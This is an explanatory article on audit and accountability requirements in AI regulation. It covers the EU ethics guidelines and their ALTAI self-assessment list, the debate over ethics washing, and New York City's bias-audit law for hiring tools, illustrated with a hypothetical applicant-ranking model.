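# Audit and accountability requirements in AI regulation: Canada's AIDA, the EU ethics guidelines and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

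## Audits, assessments and the kinds of rules that demand them

Under audit and accountability requirements in AI regulation, organisations are expected to manage the risks of their AI systems, document how they built and tested them, and let somebody examine the results. Several governments have written such rules since 2019. A European Union expert group published ethics guidelines for AI that year, and the EU's binding AI Act followed in 2024. Canada's government tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in 2022, but the bill died in January 2025. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in 2023.

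The field's vocabulary is unsettled. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warns that people often use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and that the words risk losing their meaning. A company can therefore announce that its system has passed an audit without its customers knowing what the audit involved.

### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than its use in political speech, where the word can stand for almost any virtue of an institution. The actor is a person or organisation that has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor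 may then face consequences. Some scholars thought reporting and debate were enough, but Bovens included possible consequences in his definition because without them an actor is only volunteering information. The consequence can be a fine or bad publicity, and the forum need not impose it. For example, an ombudsman may expose a failure and parliament may then act on it.

Transparency alone does not meet this definition. A company may publish a long document about its model that potential critics can use, but no one is required to read it or act on it. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), likewise treats disclosure as an input to accountability, whose effect depends on liability law, regulation and whether customers can use what they learn.

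Bovens wrote about European government, but his definition has since informed much of the writing on algorithms. By this definition, algorithmic accountability means that the organisation behind an AI system must answer to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences. Who that should be is open to argument. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that people who have suffered harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public to the actor and the forum, with courts often settling disputes over harm.

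Bovens also described accountability as retrospective, meaning that actors answer for what they have already done. Many AI rules, by contrast, require documents and tests before a product reaches anyone. These requirements can support accountability only if someone will later ask for the documents and can act on what they contain.

### A model that ranks job applicants

AI rules mostly address developers, the organisations that build AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them in their own work or services. One company can be both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable systems. It also counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends the capabilities of somebody else's existing model, for example through further training.

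In a hypothetical example of this division, a software vendor (the developer) sells employers (the deployers) a model that ranks job applicants. The vendor trained the model on several years of résumés and application-form answers submitted to its customers, along with records of which applicants the recruiters invited to interview. The model scores each new applicant from 0 to 100, and the software sorts the applicants for a vacancy by score. Recruiters read from the top of the list and seldom reach the bottom. The applicants, who are neither developers nor deployers, never see their scores and may not know that a model scored them.

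*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, recounts the case of a woman with a competitive CV who could not find work because of an error in a vetting system that many recruiters used. A data-scraping program had confused her with someone of the same name and postcode, and had put that person's alleged offence in her file. Mökander also describes a 2004 experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. A model trained on recruiters' past invitations can learn the same preference, even if its data omit applicants' race.

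### Assessments, tests, audits and certificates

The vendor could look for such faults in several ways. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, together give workable definitions of the main terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example for the ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Identifies what might go wrong | A list that includes mistaken identity, biased ranking and a leak of résumés |
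| Impact assessment | Anticipates wider effects on people, their rights or the environment | A study of whether people with career breaks would lose interviews at every employer that buys the product |
| Technical test | Determines a characteristic of the system by a set procedure | Scoring pairs of résumés that differ only in the name |
| Audit | Examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a finding | A check of whether the vendor ran the tests that its own policy requires, and whether the scores stayed within the policy's limits |
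| Certification | An independent body attests that something meets stated requirements | A certificate for the vendor's quality management |
| Conformity assessment | Demonstrates that something meets stated requirements, often before sale | The tests and documents that the vendor assembles to justify a release |

The terms overlap. An audit may include technical tests, and ISO/IEC's "conformity assessment" covers testing, inspection and certification. EU law uses "conformity assessment" more narrowly, for a procedure that a provider completes before sale. ISO/IEC calls a statement of conformity a declaration when a provider issues it for its own product, and a certification when an independent body issues it. Accreditation is a formal statement that a testing or certification body is competent and impartial.

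An audit differs from a risk or impact assessment in that its criteria exist before it starts. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an audit as a comparison of a product's real behaviour with clearly articulated expectations, and an impact assessment as a more open-ended inquiry that leaves room to reflect on trade-offs. A British government body, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021), concluded that outsiders can bring expertise to such open-ended work but that it does not strictly require independence. Because an impact assessment has no criteria set in advance, a vendor can do one badly or skip it, but can hardly fail it.

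Audits and assessments also differ in timing. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) separates impact assessment, which looks ahead, from impact evaluation, which looks back at a system already in use. Audits usually take place after a system is in use, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also describes prospective audits, which an auditor can run before release or after a major modification. The date of an audit matters because AI systems change, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If the vendor retrains the ranking model on a new year of applications, for example, last year's audit does not cover the version now on sale.

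### Testing behaviour and examining procedures

An auditor can examine what a system does or how its developer works. Mökander calls these approaches technology-oriented and process-oriented. In a technology-oriented audit of the ranking model, the auditor would feed it résumés, record the scores and look for patterns, such as lower scores for women with the same experience as men. Outsiders can sometimes do this without the vendor's cooperation, though how much they learn depends on their access to the model. In a process-oriented audit, the auditor would read the vendor's records and interview its staff to learn, for example, how they chose the training data and who can stop a release. This can uncover the cause of a fault, such as training data with too few applicants from some group, where a test of scores might show only the effect.

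Either approach can mislead on its own. The vendor might have a bias policy, a committee and a signature on every form, and still sell a model that ranks women lower. Or it might have a model that does well in this year's test, but no procedure for noticing when next year's version does worse. Mökander wants auditors to combine the approaches. Brundage and colleagues argue similarly that, for the most capable systems, an auditor who examines one component in isolation may misjudge the risk from the whole company.

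The rules divide in the same way. A process requirement is a duty to have a procedure or a document, rather than to reach a measured result. "Test the model for bias before each release and keep the report" is a process requirement. A rule that set a minimum impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group) would require a result. Mökander found in 2023 that some rules set performance standards, such as those for AI in medical devices, but that most of the regulation then in force or in draft relied on process.

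There are decent reasons to require a process rather than set a numerical limit. One process requirement can cover a ranking model, a chatbot and a credit score, whereas a numerical limit has to suit a particular use, and people may not agree on the number. The UK government's example of a bias audit shows the difficulty. It names standards that help an auditor define bias, measure it and organise the work, but leaves whoever sets the threshold to decide whether some bias is acceptable. Process requirements also carry a risk, since Mökander reports that safety audits in other industries can decay into box-ticking and create a false sense of security.

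### Who carries out the audit

A developer conducts a first-party audit itself. For the ranking model, the vendor's own data scientists would do this. A customer or other contractual partner conducts a second-party audit, as an employer would by trying out the product before buying it. A body independent of both, such as an outside audit firm, conducts a third-party audit.

Sources classify hired consultants differently. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the developer's contractors as second-party auditors and keeps "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls an auditor whom the company hires from outside "external" and uses "third-party" for regulators, journalists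 and non-profits that the company did not hire. Raji and colleagues note that investigations by journalists and academics have exposed serious faults in AI systems but do not conventionally count as audits. Sources also differ on regulators. The ISO/IEC definitions can place them in the second party, as representatives of users, while Raji and colleagues give the US Food and Drug Administration's review of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit.

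So the label matters less than who chose the auditor, who paid, who set the scope and who could keep the report private. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring software company that engaged the consultancy ORCAA for an audit. In their view, the reporting of that audit showed how a company that controls publication can manipulate even a consultant's work.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that first-party audits let developers find and correct faults while they are still building. Outsiders give these audits little credence, partly because companies seldom publish the results. Independent auditors are more credible, but they often see less, and if they arrive after deployment, the harm may already have spread.

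### Degrees of legal force

The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership studied early government policies in *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* and found measures ranging from legally binding commitments to high-level principles and voluntary guidelines.

Voluntary guidance is at the bottom. It includes the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and the AI RMF, which an EU–US roadmap quoted by NTIA describes as "not a compliance mechanism". A company can ignore guidance without breaking any law. Guidance can still become binding by contract, for instance if an employer writes it into the purchase agreement for the ranking model.

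Guidance carries more weight when a law rewards companies for following it. A legislature might, for instance, give a company a defence in court if it can show that it followed a named framework. Following the framework would remain optional, but a company that ignored it would not have that defence.

A bill is a proposed law before a legislature. It binds nobody, and legislators may rewrite it, or it may lapse, as AIDA did. Its text is still evidence of what a government meant to require. A binding law, such as the AI Act, creates duties that authorities or courts can enforce.

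The last kind of rule is the regulations and standards made under a law, which supply its detail and draw their force from it. Ministers or agencies make regulations under powers that the law gives them, and those regulations are binding. Standards bodies write technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law gives them legal weight, for example by presuming that a product that meets the standard also meets the law. A statute may require only that a developer test for bias, and leave the choice of test and the acceptable score to regulations or standards, so reading the statute alone may not be enough to know what the developer has to do.

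### Four questions for every instrument

Bovens's definition and the difference between process and result suggest four questions about any of these instruments: what must the developer or deployer do, what result counts as a pass, who checks, and what happens after a failure? *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, similarly divides accountability into an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications, and treats the relation as complete only when all five are present. The second question is separate because a rule can cover the other three in detail without defining a passing result.

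Suppose an employer's contract for the ranking model has only one sentence on bias, which requires the vendor to test the model for it every year. The sentence specifies what the vendor must do but sets no pass mark, so a report showing that women rank far below equally qualified men would satisfy it. Nobody but the vendor has to look at the report. The employer could complain if the vendor skipped the test, but would have no remedy under this sentence for a bad result. A better clause would set a limit, let an independent auditor repeat the test, and allow the employer to cancel if the model exceeded the limit. All four questions would then have answers, although the vendor would be accountable to the employer and the applicants would still have no say.

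## The EU ethics guidelines and their self-assessment list, 2018 to 2020

In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented an AI strategy to raise investment, prepare for changes in work and society, and put a suitable ethical and legal framework in place. In June it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), an independent group of 52 people, to write ethics guidelines for organisations that build or use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for the EU and its member states, including on regulation. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019), the group's former coordinator at the Commission, describes how the group worked.

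Governments, companies and campaigners had already published many lists of AI principles, and companies operating across Europe were unsure which to follow. The Commission wanted a single text that turned principles into practical steps. According to Smuha, the group also wanted to avoid guidelines that companies could adopt merely for publicity. This required engineers, lawyers and companies as well as philosophers. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Four of the 52 were philosophers.

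The group published *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that December and received more than 500 comments in six weeks. Some readers found the draft too negative about AI and others too optimistic. They disagreed most sharply about whether to discuss artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents, and Smuha reports that the experts disagreed about this too. The final version appeared on 8 April 2019.

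### From principles to questions

The Guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Their three chapters run from the abstract to the concrete. The first takes four principles from human rights law, above all the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The second derives seven requirements from them, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises:

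1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and oversee the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reproducible, and has a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: the developer protects personal data and controls the quality of data and access to it.
4. Transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with an AI system.
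5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the developer considers effects on society, future generations and other living beings.
7. Accountability: someone takes responsibility for the system and its outcomes.

The third chapter is an assessment list that turns each requirement into questions for developers and deployers. The requirement of non-discrimination, which comes from the principle of fairness, becomes a question about whether the vendor of the applicant-ranking model has a strategy against unfair bias.

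### What accountability requires

The accountability requirement has four parts. The first is auditability, which means that someone can assess the system's algorithms, data and design processes. The group thought that evaluations by internal and external auditors, and access to their reports, could make AI more trustworthy. Systems that affect fundamental rights or safety "should be able to be independently audited". The ranking model is such a system, since it can discriminate against job applicants. But the wording requires only that an audit be possible, so a vendor that kept good records and was willing to open them would comply even if no audit took place.

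The Guidelines add that auditability does not necessarily require information about business models and intellectual property to be openly available. The vendor therefore need not publish its code. It is less clear whether the vendor may withhold the code from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The sentence concerns open publication, and an auditor can hardly assess data or an algorithm without seeing them, but the Guidelines give auditors no right of access that would settle a dispute.

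The second part is minimising and reporting negative impacts. Organisations should identify, assess, document and reduce possible harm, and be able to report on the decisions that led to an outcome. Whistleblowers, trade unions and campaign groups should have protection when they raise legitimate concerns.

Requirements can also conflict, and the third part deals with these trade-offs. For example, the vendor may need data on applicants' ethnicity to test for ethnic bias, but privacy is a reason not to collect it. The Guidelines ask the vendor to identify the interests at stake, acknowledge the conflict, weigh the risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and document its decision. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form, but the developer itself decides whether one exists.

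The last part, redress, calls for accessible ways to remedy unjust harm. If the model confused an applicant with someone else, the applicant would need a way to discover the mistake and have it corrected.

The Guidelines set out what an organisation should have ready for the kind of forum Bovens described, but they do not create such a forum.

### The pilot and the revised list

The 2019 assessment list was a trial version. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, the group collected comments on it through two questionnaires (one for technical and one for non-technical respondents), fifty interviews with selected companies, and an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The group wanted to know whether people could use the list and how to improve it. The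 process could not show whether answering the questions made any AI system safer or fairer.

The comments concerned feasibility, content, structure, and the list's relation to existing rules and good practice. According to the web edition, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group shortened the list, cut duplicate questions, let users skip those that did not apply, and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It also used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation.

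The group published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, on 17 July 2020. Some of the edits removed demands as well as vague wording. One question in the 2019 list was whether the developer had ways to measure if a system was making "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions". ALTAI replaced this with a question about steps to monitor and document accuracy. "Unacceptable" is open to interpretation, but the earlier question prompted developers to decide how many errors were too many. ALTAI also repeats much of the 2019 passage on trade-offs but omits the sentence about abandoning a system when no acceptable trade-off exists.

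In ALTAI's disclaimer, the experts state that they do not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. Organisations can add questions or leave out those they consider irrelevant. The law firm blog Inside Global Tech noted that month that the list was not mandatory and that there was no certification scheme for companies to show they had followed it.

### The vendor's answers

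The group recommends completing ALTAI with a mixed team, for instance of data scientists, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. Before starting, the team should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which includes asking whether the system could discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age. The vendor of the ranking model would have to answer yes, and then say whether it has processes to test for discrimination and correct it.

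The table shows how the vendor might then answer some of ALTAI's own questions, shortened here.

| Question | What counts as an answer | The vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have mechanisms that make the system auditable, such as logs and records of where training data came from? | Yes or no | Yes. It logs every score and knows which customers supplied the data. |
| Can independent third parties audit the system? | Yes or no | Yes, though none has. |
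| Did you plan for outside guidance or third-party auditing, and does it continue after development? | Yes or no | A consultant advised on the design and then left. |
| Can suppliers, users, applicants or workers report risks and biases? | Yes or no | Employers can. Applicants do not know that the model exists. |
| Do you monitor and document accuracy? | Yes or no, with records behind it | Yes, every month. |
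| Do you use a quantitative analysis or metrics to test your definition of fairness? | A measurement of the vendor's choosing | Yes. It compares how often men and women reach the top fifth of the list. |
| Have you built in mechanisms for redress? | Yes or no | No. |

The self-assessment list is useful up to a point. A team that had never thought about applicants would discover that applicants have no way to complain or get redress. The questions on auditability would also prompt the team to keep records that an auditor could use later.

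The fairness question requires a measurement but sets no limit on the result. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and the model places 25% of the men and 15% of the women in the top fifth. The impact ratio is 15 divided by 25, or 0.6, so a woman is 60% as likely as a man to reach the part of the list that recruiters read most. The vendor can still answer yes, because it has measured the difference. Other questions cover whether the vendor considered alternative definitions of fairness and consulted the communities affected, and for these too the only unsatisfactory answer is no.

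The vendor trained its model on recruiters' past invitations, so it would probably measure accuracy by how well the scores predict whom recruiters invite. If the recruiters preferred men, a model that copied the preference would be more accurate by this measure. A footnote in ALTAI warns that accuracy may be the wrong metric for some applications and suggests also monitoring false positives and false negatives. But for the ranking model, these would have the same fault, because the recruiters' decisions would still define which answers were correct.

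Elsewhere in the list, developers have to say whether they defined risks, risk metrics and risk levels for each use, but the list again doesn't specify what level is tolerable. One of the few questions that call for a number is how long the developer will provide security updates.

Completing ALTAI is closer to an impact assessment than to an audit. ALTAI's glossary defines an audit as an independent examination, which a self-assessment cannot be.

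### Applying the list to real systems

Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, designed an audit procedure around ALTAI and piloted it on two real uses of machine learning at organisations in etami, a consortium for trustworthy AI. They started from the complaint that ethics guidelines are mostly too abstract to affect what developers do. Auditors normally begin with a catalogue of known risks, but such a catalogue is hard to find for machine learning, so the researchers used ALTAI instead.

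In the first phase, their auditor divides the system's life into four stages: specifying the problem, managing data, managing the model, and deployment. Each ALTAI question belongs to the stage where it matters, and the auditor selects the ones relevant to the system. In the second phase, the auditor gathers evidence from documents the developer discloses and from experiments on the system. The final report also states what should prompt another audit, such as use of the system in a new social setting.

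This procedure gives the auditor evidence instead of the developer's "yes", but the auditor still needs a standard to judge that evidence by. Benbouzid and colleagues point out that machine learning has more than 20 measures of quality, many of which contradict each other. An auditor who only checks whether a system meets the developer's own definition of quality will miss whatever that definition leaves out. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore suggest that developers argue in writing why their system is good enough to use, so that the auditor can challenge the argument, and that auditors devise their own tests where existing ones look inadequate. With the ranking model, the vendor might find nothing wrong when checking it against past invitations, while an auditor who changed only the names on résumés could expose the bias. However, such custom tests make audits harder to compare.

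In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021), Borg, Bronson and colleagues applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system under development. Most of the list suited the project, but they judged some questions on human agency and transparency irrelevant, and thought that a supplier alone could not answer the broad questions about society and the environment. They recommended a less repetitive list, with versions for different industries and stages of development. Neither project compared developers who used ALTAI with those who did not, so how far the list reduces harm remains unknown.

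Mökander and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the expert group, made a more general proposal in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021). In ethics-based auditing, an auditor checks the conduct of an organisation or a system against ethical principles, which can go beyond the law. Mökander and Floridi want audits to be continuous and constructive, to cover the whole system, and to be supported by public policy and incentives. Their approach would add an examiner to the Guidelines, which ALTAI does not do. Someone would still have to decide what "fair" means for a particular product before an auditor could report that it is unfair, which is the difficulty Benbouzid and colleagues met.

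### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger became the Guidelines' best-known critic from inside the group. In his slides he defined "ethics washing" as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He wanted binding, enforceable rules made through a full democratic process.

Metzinger's main evidence was what happened to the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta, 2019) reported his account. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define the red lines. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Industry representatives then pressed for the term itself to be removed, and neither "red lines"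 nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave a similar account. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby association Digitaleurope, as a leading opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so this account comes from the side that lost the dispute. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 members, half of the group, as industry representatives when they included lobby associations. Pachl found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

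Smuha notes that the Guidelines still list covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as critical concerns that need careful consideration. The Guidelines also treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not open to balancing. Metzinger therefore goes too far when he complains that they no longer contain any non-negotiable principles. But he was right that they do not rule out any particular use of AI, which was the point that mattered most to him.

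Academics, as well as industry, pressed for deletions. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including systems that might become independent of people or develop consciousness. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. A footnote noting the members' disagreement remained.

Metzinger's April 2019 newspaper article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, also attacked the central idea. He called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy, and argued that robust AI will make an untrustworthy company more effective at behaving badly. The objection applies especially to self-assessment, because ALTAI relies on the honesty of whoever fills it in, and the least honest developers have the most reason to answer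 yes.

Wagner objected that texts such as an earlier statement by the Commission's ethics advisers blur the distinction between fundamental rights and ethical principles. A person can enforce a right in court, and presenting it as an ethical aspiration can make it look optional. Molavi (2019) found weaknesses in how the Guidelines would turn principles into practice and likewise argued for effective red lines.

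### Guidance as preparation for law

Defenders reply that the Guidelines were never meant to replace law. Smuha points out that the Commission's 2018 strategy already included a legal framework, and that the group was to advise on it in its second document. In that document, published on 26 June 2019, the group called on governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals, one of the uses that Metzinger had wanted to rule out. It had not put this prohibition to companies. This makes some sense, because only a legislature can forbid a practice to those who would ignore advice. Mökander and Floridi similarly argue that ethics-based auditing can help lawmaking as well as the organisations that are audited.

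Metzinger criticised the Guidelines harshly, but he also praised them. Haggstrom, who had worked with him on unsuccessful proposals for the text and shared his disappointment, quotes his view in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that their legal anchoring in European values was "excellent". Metzinger also considered them a good first step and the best document of their kind in the world. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine on higher education, he said that the basic European idea was exactly right, because ethically trustworthy technology could set Europe apart from American and Chinese competitors.

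The charge of delay is harder to dismiss. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines in time. The pause lasted some months, and nobody knows whether legislation would have come sooner without it. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on regulating AI, which disappointed many of the experts. Two of the group's ethicists complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own advisers.

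The Commission proposed a law in April 2021, and the resulting AI Act of 2024 refers to the seven requirements in its preamble and prohibits some forms of social scoring. The most serious form of Metzinger's charge, that ethics replaces regulation, therefore does not hold here. But five years passed between the Guidelines and the Act. In that time, the vendor of a ranking model had duties under data protection and discrimination law but did not have to answer any of the questions in ALTAI.

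## The first compulsory audits, of New York hiring tools and large EU platforms

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, two other laws made audits compulsory. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. Companies have since published several years of audits under both laws.

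### The tools that Local Law 144 covers

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 as the first of its kind in the United States. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, went through two drafts and two public hearings before settling the detailed rules. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, the date CIO Dive had reported.

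The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are products of machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. According to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion.

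The law applies to an employer that buys the applicant-ranking model if its recruiters simply invite whoever scores highest. But if the employer maintains that they treat the score as one consideration among several, it can decide that the law does not apply, and it need not tell anyone. The original proposal would have covered most such tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying helped to narrow the definition and to confine the audits to sex and race, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age (summarised in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

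An employer that uses a covered tool has three duties:

- An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer must post a summary of the latest results in a conspicuous place on its website.
- It must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and what characteristics the tool assesses, and inform them that they can request an alternative process or an accommodation.

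Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day. All three duties fall on the deployer, not on the vendor of the ranking model. But the rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a vendor can arrange one audit for many customers to post.

### The impact ratio

The auditor has to compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects applicants, the comparison starts from each group's selection rate:

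*selection rate = applicants selected from the group ÷ all applicants in the group*

For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor uses a scoring rate:

*scoring rate = applicants in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all applicants in the group*

In both cases, the impact ratio is the group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

Suppose an employer sets the ranking model to advance everyone above a certain score. Of 400 applicants in group A, 120 advance, a selection rate of 30%. Of 300 applicants in group B, 60 advance, a rate of 20%. Group B's impact ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.30, or 0.67.

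Under the long-standing four-fifths rule, US agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. Group B has 60 successful applicants and would need 72 to reach 0.8. The rule is not the legal test of discrimination, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

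Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer could post 0.67, or even 0.1, and keep using the tool. The figure might help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, but the city's audit rule would not require the employer to do anything more about a low ratio.

The result also depends on which of the two rates the auditor uses. Suppose the auditor treats the same model as a scoring tool. Of the 700 applicants, 350 score above the median: 216 from group A (54%) and 134 from group B (45%). The impact ratio is now 0.83, which is above four-fifths. But recruiters who read from the top of the list seldom reach the median, so 0.67 is closer to what applicants experience. Gerchick and colleagues make the same general objection, that the required measures often do not reflect how employers use the tools.

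### What employers published

"Null Compliance", a study by Wright and colleagues, systematically searched employers' websites for audit reports and notices to candidates. It found 13 of each, as Gerchick and colleagues recount, although automated hiring software is widely used. An employer that posts neither may use no hiring tool, may have judged that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

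Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Thirty-one organisations, including some vendors, had posted them. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies used applicant tracking software, though not all such software ranks or selects people. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no register. Some employers had posted the reports in unexpected parts of their websites, and others had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same address. For the 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find only 13 follow-up reports from 2024.

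In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because a report contains about 30 ratios on average and a single low one puts the audit among the 53%. In Gerchick and colleagues' sample, all the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Neither study shows what the ratios would be at employers that published nothing, which may have had worse results to hide.

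Even the published ratios are shaky, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. The rules forbid auditors to infer it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, so these applicants drop out of the calculation. Some were missing from 83% of the audits. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if every missing applicant belonged to it:

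*selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)*

If 200 people in the example had left the question blank, group B's true rate could be between 12% (60 out of 500) and 52% (260 out of 500). With group A's rate still at 30%, group B's impact ratio could be between 0.4 and 1.73. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the sample could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

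The rules also allow an auditor to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, but do not specify how to produce it. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be roughly equal across groups, whatever the real tool does. When auditors used real data, the pooling rule let an employer post an audit containing few or none of its own applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also reported difficulties with the law's data and metrics. They work for Eticas, an audit firm that built software to run the required tests.

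Companies still made large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The agency had relied mainly on complaints, which rejected applicants are unlikely to make if they do not know that software scored them. It had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its intake system was working, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper.

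DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 possible violations. Nobody had yet investigated these, but the gap is too large to explain by differences of opinion. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

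Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025. DCWP has since become more forceful in general. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under Commissioner Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission, and mentions increased funding and staff. These changes concern the agency's work as a whole, and it is uncertain whether hiring tools will be a priority. The law's three duties were unchanged in Cunningham and Witt's August 2026 account.

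Other states have not copied the audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, a limit on results that New York City's audit law does not set. Illinois also requires employers to notify employees that they use AI, but it does not require an audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits, although courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing.

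### Yearly audits of very large platforms

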